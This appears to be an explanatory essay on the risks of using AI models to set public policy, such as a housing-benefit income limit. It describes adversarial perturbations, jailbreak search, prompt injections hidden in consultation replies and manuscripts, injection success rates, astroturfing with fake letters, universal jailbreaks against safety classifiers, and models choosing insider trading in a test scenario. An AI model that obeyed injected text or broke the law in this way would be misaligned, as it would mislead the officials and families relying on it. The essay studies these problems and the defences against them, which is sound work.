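A factory that wants an easier pollution target has to work out which changes to its emissions report would lead the algorithm to set one. Researchers first solved a similar problem for image classifiers, and their work helps explain why small changes to an input can alter a model's answer.

### How many small changes add up

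To a classifier $f$, a picture $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Suppose $f$ labels $x$ correctly. An adversarial perturbation is a list of changes $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The norm $\lVert \delta \rVert$ measures the size of the change. It is often the largest change to any single pixel, so an attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. Researchers choose $\varepsilon$ small enough that a person would still give the picture the same label.

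Early explanations of why such perturbations exist blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued almost the opposite: networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker can raise every input that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lower every input that has a negative weight by $\varepsilon$, so that each change pushes the score up. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score rises by

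$$w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon m n$$

With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and changes of 0.01 each, the score moves by 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1. If the model answers "for" when the score is above zero and "against" when it is below, a set of inputs that scored −0.5 now scores 0.5, and the answer changes from "against" to "for", even though each change contributed only 0.001. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.03. Someone who tested the model by adding random noise would therefore think it was very stable.

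Goodfellow and colleagues attacked deep networks as if they were linear, although overall they are not. The attack changed each pixel by a fixed amount, $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raised the network's error. On a standard set of handwritten digits, one network then misread 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were large enough to see, but people could still read the digits. A ministry that had its model flag low-confidence files might therefore miss the ones someone had tampered with.

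Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a defence now called adversarial training, in which they kept generating new adversarial examples during training and taught the network to label them correctly. This cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise left it above 86%. The defended network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%.

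### Real clues that are easy to fake

On the linear account, adversarial examples exploit a weakness in how networks compute. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced them to the data instead. They argued that networks learn some "non-robust features", clues that do predict the right label but that people don't notice and attackers can easily reverse.

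Suppose a model sorts letters by whether a landlord or a tenant wrote them, and landlords use the phrase "per annum" more often. Relying on that phrase will help the model sort ordinary letters correctly, but it also lets a tenant pass for a landlord just by adding "per annum" to a letter.

To put this formally, let $y$ be $+1$ for a landlord's letter and $-1$ for a tenant's, and let $g(x)$ measure some feature of the letter $x$, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to be high for landlords and low for tenants:

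$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot g(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the most damaging change in the permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y \cdot g(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

"Per annum" passes the first test but fails the second. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it does not favor features that pass both tests.

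To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each picture very slightly so that a trained network classified it wrongly, such as a dog as a cat, and then changed its label to match the wrong class. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled. A fresh network trained on it classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, where guessing would get 10% and normal training gets 95.3%. In a harder version, they gave all the dogs the same wrong label, all the cats another, and so on, so that the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong class. A network trained on this version still got 43.7%. The invisible alterations must therefore have carried information about what cats look like to a network.

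Other researchers dispute how far this goes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust features are useful in any general sense. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples use no such features and are better described as bugs in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes, so the accounts can all be partly right.

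If the weaknesses of a ministry's model were blind spots in its own weights, an outsider without a copy would struggle to find them, and retraining might remove them. If they were non-robust features, other models trained on similar data would probably share them, which would help explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Training the ministry's model to ignore those features might also make it less accurate on files that nobody had tampered with.

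### From pixels to sentences

An attack on text has to choose among whole tokens. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) used gradients to guide that choice while searching for a string of text that would jailbreak open models, whose weights anyone can inspect. The results worried people because one string could work for many different requests, and strings found on open models could also work on closed ones. The work is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what models resist, but it showed that methods developed on images could carry over to chatbots.

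The limit on $\varepsilon$ has no natural counterpart in a public consultation. An image attack has to stay small so that the right answer doesn't change, but a landlords' association can write whatever it likes, and its submission has to look respectable only if a person will also read it. Many attacks on language models, including prompt injections, are now ordinary sentences written by people or other models.

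### Where outsiders' text gets in

Public consultations give outsiders an easy way to put text in front of the model, since people can sometimes reply under any name they like, but there are other ways. A company bidding for a government contract writes the tender document on which the government will judge it. Academics submit expert evidence, and lobbyists send briefing papers and suggested amendments. A model might give some of these extra weight because of who signed them. If the model looks up average rents on the web, the owner of any page it retrieves can also influence it without sending the ministry anything.

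These routes differ in how much an attacker risks. If officials find a hidden instruction in a tender, they know which company to exclude. They can do much less about an anonymous reply or a web page. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic also points out that an attacker doesn't have to pick a target, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises it. If ten ministries used the same model, one web page about rents could in principle mislead them all.

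An interested party can also send many submissions. Suppose 2,000 people reply to the housing consultation, of whom 1,200 want the lower income limit and 800 want the higher one. The association then adds 1,000 AI-written letters from invented people who want the higher limit. Now 1,800 of the 3,000 letters, or 60%, favour the higher limit. The added letters need not contain any instructions or false statements about housing, so a filter for prompt injections would not catch them.

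Models can already run this sort of operation. Anthropic built simulated social media platforms and told models to conduct influence campaigns lasting several weeks, using many fake accounts and coping with bans. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with reduced training to refuse harmful requests scored 29.5 out of 32 on one campaign and 28.5 on the other. The fully trained version refused to take part, so a lobbyist would need a model with weaker refusals. Anthropic warns that success with simulated people may not carry over to real ones, but that is less reassuring when the target is an AI policymaker, which is also a model.

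Because a consultation is not a vote, a ministry could tell its model to consider each argument once, however many letters contain it. This would weaken the attack, but the ministry would lose a rough guide to how many people care. Checking that every respondent exists would preserve that information but make it harder for honest people to reply.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Some scientists use LLMs to help them review papers, and some authors have tried to influence these reviews by writing instructions to the AI into their papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 papers on a public preprint server that contained such instructions, hidden from human readers. Ten had instructions to write a positive review, in some cases without mentioning any negatives. Three had instructions to recommend acceptance, and two had both. The other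 three had more detailed instructions, which outlined the strengths the review should describe.

A company bidding for a contract is in much the same position as these authors. It writes the document, gains from a favourable decision, and can guess that a model will help make that decision. The authors also took the risk under their own names, for a reward worth far less than most government contracts.

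But eighteen papers is a tiny number, and the list doesn't show that any of them got a better review. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested several kinds of injection on commercial models' reviews of 26 papers, and reports that some were not very effective. The known cases were also crude, since anyone who suspects a paper can search its text for instructions to an AI reviewer. That search would miss an author who instead chose phrases that models happen to rate highly.

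### How often injections work on agents

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent partway through an ordinary task was about to read something the attacker had written. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of this out of the agent's final reply to the user.

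In one scenario, a user asked an agent to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email got the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. If the same thing happened with the housing consultation, an official might receive a sensible summary that never mentioned the tenants' union.

Attacks succeeded at least some of the time against all 13 models, from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the main results. The most successful broad strategies were imitating the model's own reasoning, telling it to skip its safety checks, and promising rewards or threatening punishments, each of which worked about 4% of the time. Attacks based on a single template, which presented the task as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

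The attackers could see the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that outsiders usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single exchange with the agent. But most of the models ran with extended reasoning turned off, and an attack usually did not count if it left a visible sign, even when it caused the harmful action. The models are also old by December 2026 standards.

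The competition also produced evidence on whether keeping its model private would protect a ministry. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An association would therefore do best to rehearse on the most robust model it could get. Secrecy would protect a ministry better if its private model were more robust than any model the public could use.

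Models released since then resist known attacks much better. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, collects successful attacks into a benchmark and estimates how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Fable 5.1, and between 24% and 53% for most of the models from other developers in its comparison.

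A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because developers know roughly what to expect and attackers switch to new methods. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure was 20.0% in the system card Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, but 27.0% on a version of the benchmark that included newer attacks.

For a harder test, Anthropic uses an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. The newest version made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding tasks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, first without and then with a filter that checks material for injected instructions before the model acts on it. All the models used extended reasoning.

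| Model | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% |

The previous version of this attacker succeeded on only 2.7% of its attempts against Opus 5. The model was the same in both tests, but the newer attacker had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Because a better attacker can change the success rate this much, it is hard to know how much to trust any low figure.

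Fable 5.1's figure includes requests answered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a separate safety filter redirects requests it flags as possible hacking. Opus 4.8 received about 64% of the requests and accounted for every successful attack. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which is encouraging, although the filter may have removed the requests most likely to cause trouble. A government would still depend on the whole system, and families could lose their benefit if either model were fooled.

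Anthropic considers this a stress test because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 tasks used to test it. Ordinary criminals rarely get to practice on the exact tasks they will attack. A lobbyist might come closer, since a ministry publishes its consultation questions and anyone can put them to a public model.

Attacks succeeded much less often outside coding. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, only two of 2,800 attempts to mislead it succeeded. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 in a similar setting worked 17.8% of the time, though the tests may not be directly comparable. With all of Anthropic's safeguards on, none of 1,100 attempts to mislead Fable 5.1 through a web browser succeeded, although red-teamers had developed those attacks on an older model. Anthropic has since released a successor, Fable 5.2.

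### How well the defences work

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's rules take priority over the user's requests, and text in a document should have no authority. OpenAI teaches this through a modern form of adversarial training. An automated attacker called GPT-Red looks for injections that work, and the model learns to resist them.

The training seems to help more with direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's rules, than with indirect ones, in which the instructions are hidden in documents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. GPT-6 Astra has since failed on 0.21% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests. Gray Swan's 8.5% is higher partly because its test allowed 15 attempts,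 and partly because it used attacks that had already succeeded against some model.

More reasoning at run time usually helps too, perhaps because it makes the model more likely to detect that an instruction isn't part of its task. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed old attacks on Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, 35% worked without extended reasoning and 30% with it. In Anthropic's screen-based tests, reasoning cut the attacks' success rate against Opus 5 from 3.57% to 0.18%. But against the strongest attacker in coding tasks, reasoning raised the rate for Opus 5 from 84.9% to 90.9%, while it halved the rate for Sonnet 5.

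Another approach is to assume that some injections will always get through and design the system to limit the damage. Dziemian and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. For the housing benefit, one model might read each submission and fill in a form that records who wrote it, which limit they want and what rents they report. A second model would see only the forms and set the limit from them. A hidden command could spoil the form for its own submission, but its wording would never reach the second model.

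This protection would also make the second model miss any good argument that did not fit the form. Allowing more free text in the form would leave more room for an attack.

Defences have a poor record once attackers know about them. According to Dziemian and colleagues' summary of *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), attacks that adapt to a defence have easily beaten some defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

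Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, thinks AI companies' training has made prompt injection much harder. He discusses an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood some 6,000 attempts to make it misbehave, but he would still not use such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. Even if the attempts were independent, 6,000 failed attempts would only show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 2,000 would succeed, and a cleverer attacker might do better. Some decisions about a benefit can cause damage that is hard to reverse. A family that loses its home because the income limit was set wrongly may not get it back, even if the ministry corrects the limit the next year.

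Instruction hierarchies and separate models are ways to stop a system from obeying text that it should only read. They work fairly well for an agent that handles email, because a marketing message should never determine which other messages its user sees. A consultation response, however, is supposed to affect the decision. If the association's submission leads the model to raise the limit from £30,000 to £33,000, the ministry may be unable to tell whether good evidence or carefully chosen wording caused the change.

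The competition and the system cards did not test for this. Dziemian and colleagues chose actions that were clearly against the user's wishes, and left less clear-cut cases to later work. The closest evidence is the false article that misled GPT-5 in Shah and Ozgur's artificial internet and the invented consensus in Yanjie He's policy questions. Both made models less accurate by giving them false information, which an instruction hierarchy is not designed to prevent. A direct test would be to give a model a realistic consultation with a known best answer, and pay people to try to steer it away from that answer.

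## Whether a model decides the same case the same way twice

An AI policymaker could be unreliable even if nobody tried to steer it. Suppose the ministry's model also decides who gets an exemption from the income limit. Two families with the same income, rent and number of children apply. If the model exempts one and refuses the other, the family it refuses has a fair complaint.

### Why consistency matters

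*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) describes a Virginia judge, James Shull, who settled a child custody case by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench. The coin toss gave both parents an equal chance but gave the loser no reason for losing. Erratic benefits decisions have the same fault. They also make it hard for families to plan, and they favour people with the time to apply again.

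An erratic official affects only the cases they handle, but a single model might decide every case in the country. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) cites an argument that arbitrariness on this scale matters morally in its own right.

If a model could as easily have set the income limit at £28,000 as at £32,000 on the same evidence, whether a family that earns £30,000 gets help depends on luck. The limit, once set, applies to everyone, so two identical families still get the same result.

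A model can make bad decisions in several ways. It may answer the same text differently on two occasions because of random sampling or rounding. It may answer each text consistently but give different answers to two wordings of the same facts. Or it may be consistent but wrong, for example by always applying this year's limit to last year's claims.

Random variation and sensitivity to wording add up in a simple way. Let $p_w$ be the probability that the model grants an exemption when the family uses wording $w$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_w$ over all wordings. The variance of the decision is then

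$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[p_w(1-p_w)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_w(p_w)$$

where the first term on the right comes from random sampling and the second from wording. Suppose half of families write formally and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half write informally and succeed 10% of the time. The total variance is 0.25, of which sampling contributes 0.09 and wording 0.16. If the ministry now makes the model always give its likelier answer, the sampling term falls to zero, but the wording term rises to 0.25. Each family would get the same answer however often it applied, and that answer would depend entirely on its prose style. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) makes the general point that a model can gain one kind of stability while losing the other.

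### Asking the same question again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured random variation on hard legal questions using 500 US appeal cases on which the three judges had split two to one. They had a model condense each case into the facts and the best arguments for each side. They then asked each of three models 20 times which side should win each case, with the temperature at zero. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. One differing answer in 20 was enough to count as a change, so these figures overstate how erratic the models usually were. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument.

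Those models are old, and the questions had divided judges. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) reports a more routine test of newer models, in which each model decided five times who should have access to each of 105 documents. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same answers all five times on 52% of the documents, Claude Sonnet 5 on 62% and GPT-5.4 on 76%. Each document involved 24 separate access decisions, and Opus 4.8's answer varied on only 115 of the 2,520, or about 5%. But the number of times it wrongly gave someone access ranged from 34 to 57 per run. GPT-5.4 made nine such mistakes on every run.

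Developers can make random variation very small. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five specialised decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. Each model judged 50 pairs of answers twice. Four made the same choice both times for every pair, and the fifth did so for 96% of the pairs.

### The insider-trading experiment

Sensitivity to wording is harder to remove. Aithos, which researches how reliably AI systems make decisions, tested it with a scenario from earlier work on deception. The model plays a trading agent whose company faces bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about a surprise merger and adds that management would be unhappy if anyone discovered them using inside information. The model can buy the shares, which would be illegal, or leave them alone.

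Aithos gave the scenario to seven models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 235B. The researchers wrote 36 versions that kept the dilemma but changed the names, sentence structure, punctuation or layout. They ran each version 300 times at a temperature of 0.7.

Changing only the company's name greatly changed how often Llama 3.3 broke the law. It did so in 43.0% of runs when it worked for Meridian Partners, 53.0% for Granite Capital, 77.3% for WhiteStone Inc and 88.3% for Phoenix Asset Management. With 300 runs, chance would rarely move any of these rates by more than about six percentage points. Across all the formulations, Llama's highest and lowest rates were 88.7 points apart. DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen were also very unstable, and three of the four models never broke the law under one formulation but broke it at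 least 70% of the time under another. Changes to wording had the largest average effect.

Some of the rewrites made small changes of substance. One changed the share's loss from 7% to 8% and the merger to an acquisition. These differences shouldn't matter to a sensible trader, but the change of company name is a cleaner test. All four models broke the law more often on the published version of the scenario than on the average rewrite. They may have learned from the published paper. If so, a ministry that tested its model on well-known examples could get a misleading result.

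GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B each refused to trade on the tip in every run under every formulation, with 10,800 runs per model. If the runs were independent, the true violation rate on these formulations is very probably below 1 in 3,600. So a model can be insensitive to wording on some questions.

But insider trading is plainly forbidden, and the colleague all but admits to it in the message. Developers can train a model to refuse such things, and a model that strongly favours refusing will not change its answer because of a company name. Most policy choices have no such clear answer. No rule requires the income limit to be £30,000 rather than £32,000, and a ministry needs a figure, so the model can't just refuse.

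### Close calls and clear cases

Other experiments support the idea that models are much more consistent on clear cases. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had models label requirements by whether an automated checker could verify them, then label them again after neutral rewording. A Claude Opus model contradicted itself on 33% of borderline requirements and 5% of clear ones, and GPT-4o did so on 44% and 7%.

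Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found the same contrast in older models. They used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail, and presented each one in 16 formats, for example by swapping the order of the options or relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". The largest of the four open models, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in all 16 formats on 12.61% of dilemmas, and the smallest never did. When the choice was between killing people and sparing them, the models were accurate across formats.

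Results are less extreme for everyday moral problems. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. One model altered each post while keeping the conflict the same, and four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided who was at fault. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is hardly more than chance, since verdicts on identical text differed 4% to 13% of the time. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Verdicts were least stable on ambiguous cases, especially ones where nobody was to blame.

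The instructions affected the verdict even more than the story did. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied how they asked for a verdict, only 35.7% of verdicts were the same under all three methods. Some of the disagreement may come from labelling, because one method let the model answer freely and had another model sort its answer into a category. Two people who did the same sorting agreed only 66.1% of the time. Still, a ministry has to choose some set of instructions, and that choice could decide cases without anyone intending it to.

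Priest's experiment is the closest to ordinary government work. It used 1,000 complaints from US consumers about financial companies. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. The styles were meant to suggest people of different ages, places, levels of education and social class. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a specialised decision model then decided whether each customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time.

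The models awarded money in only about a tenth of cases, so even a low rate of disagreement affects a large share of the awards. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 8.6% of the time, and its decisions on two versions of the same complaint differed 3.8% of the time. So if one version of a complaint won money, another version would have lost about 22% of the time. For GPT-5-mini the figure is about 28%. Some rewrites changed a fact by accident, but most of the instability remained when Priest excluded the rewrites that two independent models had flagged.

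The models' decisions still depended on the facts. Priest had a model edit 200 of the complaints to produce two versions of each, one adding a documented bank error and the other making the problem the customer's own fault. Outcomes differed between these versions by at least 49 times the largest average gap between groups of styles. Those group gaps were under half a percentage point and slightly favored older, better-educated and wealthier styles. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style removed most of GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and class, but it did not make individual decisions detectably more stable, perhaps because the plain version was another rewording.

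### Consistent mistakes

A model can also be reliably wrong. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of an agent's results on a task as

$$(2p-1)^2$$

where $p$ is how often it succeeds. A task that the agent completes half the time scores 0 and one it completes 90% of the time scores 0.64. A task that it fails every time scores a perfect 1.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a systematic error of this sort. In 2021 China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes, but courts still apply the old law to many disputes that began before then. Huang and colleagues gave nine models the facts of real cases and asked which provisions governed them. All nine scored above 70% when the new law applied and below 25% when the old law did. Claude Opus 4.6 never scored above 3% on old-law cases, however much reasoning it used.

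When shown a provision, the models correctly identified whether it came from the new code or an older statute at least 88% of the time. Yet even with hints about the issue, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only about 50% on old-law cases, up from about 14% without them. A housing model with this weakness would repeatedly apply the new income limit to old claims, so asking it twice would not reveal the mistake.

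Models also invent legal sources. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), one evaluation of commercial legal research tools found invented or unsupported material in 17% to 33% of answers, and another found that general-purpose models produced such material at least 58% of the time. The rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024.

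Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, looked for similar errors in legislative work. They gave six models 15 Romanian law proposals and asked for the official memorandum explaining why each law was needed. The models each wrote five memoranda per proposal, 450 in all. Another model compared these with the real ones and scored them out of 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6, while three open models from Meta averaged between 3.75 and 4.00. Scores for the same proposal varied only moderately from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.37 points depending on the model.

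The models did best on laws that followed a familiar template, such as those implementing EU directives, which averaged 4.53. They did worst on unusual political proposals, such as one to reserve funds for a particular religious institution, which averaged 3.93. Haiku 4.5 tended to find the right kinds of argument but support them with invented article numbers or wrong dates, which a busy legislator might not check.

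These scores are probably too high, because the judging model favoured longer answers and never gave less than 3. The official memorandum is also an odd standard, since it contains only the reasons a law's backers chose to publish. Explaining a law is also easier than choosing one. Even so, an AI policymaker would have to give reasons for its decisions, and plausible invented reasons would make a bad decision harder to spot.

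### Whether newer models are more consistent

The evidence for improvement is mixed. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026, and their tasks differ so much that it is hard to see a trend. The best guide is Rabanser and colleagues' comparison over two years, which found only small gains in reliability overall.

Recent models are far from random, though. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had two of them compare research ideas twice, with the order reversed the second time. On novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, GPT-5.6 Sol kept the same preference at least 89.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 at least 80.3%. On significance and clarity, which are perhaps vaguer, Opus 4.8 did so only 72% to 76% of the time.

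More capable models are not always more consistent. In the document-access test, the small GPT-5.4-nano was inconsistent on 13 decisions, compared with 40 for the full GPT-5.4. It also made more mistakes. Most likely, developers have made models very consistent on the questions they trained them for, but models remain inconsistent on close calls.

### From written scenarios to real decisions

These results would matter less if a model's answers to written scenarios didn't predict what it does when it can act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that they probably don't. A test scenario is a short text that picks out the relevant facts, and the model usually chooses from a few options and then stops. An agent at work gets a stream of emails, files and chat that may never state the important fact outright. It builds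 its own course of action from many small steps, responds to what happens, and runs inside software that gives it memory and prompts it to plan.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out as agents. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open.

This objection weakens the good results as much as the bad ones. GPT-5's perfect record on the insider-trading scenario may be weak evidence of how it would behave with a real brokerage account. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also treat sensitivity to wording as a reason for distrust. If a model predicts different behaviour from two descriptions of the same situation, at least one prediction must be false.

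How far the objection applies depends on the job. Priest's test closely resembles the work of a model that reads one application and answers yes or no. But a ministry can learn much less from short scenarios about an agent, such as a model that spends a month gathering evidence on rents before it sets the limit.

### Are people any more consistent?

Human officials are inconsistent too. Every case in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test had split three experienced judges who heard the same arguments. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme estimate that US federal appeal courts have produced about 13,000 split decisions suitable for such a test since 1950. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that people's moral judgements also shift with how the outcome is described, how emotional the case is and how close they are to those involved.

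*Distill, Debate, Discover* allows a direct comparison of people and models, though on research ideas rather than law. Two people who compared the same pair of ideas gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 agreed 82% of the time. Much of the difference came from ties, because one person often saw a tie where the other had a preference. Two people rarely preferred opposite ideas, and the two models did so about as rarely.

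Replacing a hundred caseworkers with one model would therefore probably make a family's result depend less on who handled its file. But models can agree and still be wrong. The three models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of questions but matched the courts on only 46% to 54%, about as often as guessing would.

Human disagreement is also easier to see. A judge who disagrees with the majority can publish a dissent, which shows the losing side that the case was close and may help with an appeal. Running a model once doesn't show whether it would have decided differently had the application been worded another way. The ministry could check by running each application several times in different wordings, and send those with split decisions to a person.

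## Whether avoiding bad laws is harder than avoiding banned outputs

A model could give the same answer to every wording of a question and still recommend a bad law. Developers have years of experience preventing banned outputs, which looks like a similar problem. How much that experience would help a model avoid bad laws depends on how the bans work.

### How developers ban outputs

OpenAI describes three layers of protection against people who want its models' help with cyberattacks. It trains the models to refuse, runs classifiers alongside them as guardrails, and analyses past use to find and stop abusers.

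*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic trains its own classifiers. Anthropic starts with a plain-English list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes requests and answers of each kind. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these, adds known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the results. In use, one classifier checks each request. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

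This method depends on examples being easy to label. When developers ask a model for an example of a restricted answer, they already know how to label it, so they can produce as many labelled examples as they need.

### How well the bans hold

The most serious failure is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most of the forbidden requests in a field. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for one in an early version of its classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for success. Sharma and colleagues estimate that those who took part spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

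That version also refused many harmless requests. A more practical version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and refused about one more request in every 260. Anthropic says a bug-bounty programme still found one universal jailbreak against it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes the successor, which evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it. A check of the model's internal activity, which uses very little compute, screens every exchange, and a stronger classifier examines only the suspicious ones. The new system refuses about one harmless request in 2,000. In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, Anthropic's testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

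Some other developers' bans are far weaker. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, for FAR.AI. It refused every harmful request they made plainly, so a ministry that tested only plain requests would have found no failures. But when they used three fairly simple attacks, it failed between 98% and 100% of the time in every field they tested. One of the attacks had circulated on social media for use against an older DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one unchanged.

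Anthropic and FAR.AI used different attacks, so these results don't show exactly how far apart the two systems are. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, put four models through the same tests and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

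Those estimates assume a low-effort attacker who relies on FAR.AI's automated tools, and experts do better. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. The institute also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, according to Callahan's *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*. OpenAI had itself spent over 700,000 hours of chip time searching for such jailbreaks. OpenAI says its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust.

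Some of this robustness comes from blocking requests that are probably fine. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says that Fable 5's was much larger than any earlier model's. This blocking can also lower scores on tests of ordinary ability. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when an older model answered the ones Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

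Developers cannot completely prevent banned outputs, and Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. But the best systems now resist most attacks, so it is less convincing to argue that developers who fail to prevent banned outputs, the easier problem, must also fail to prevent bad laws. If bad laws are harder to avoid, there should be reasons specific to laws.

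### What the mathematics rules out

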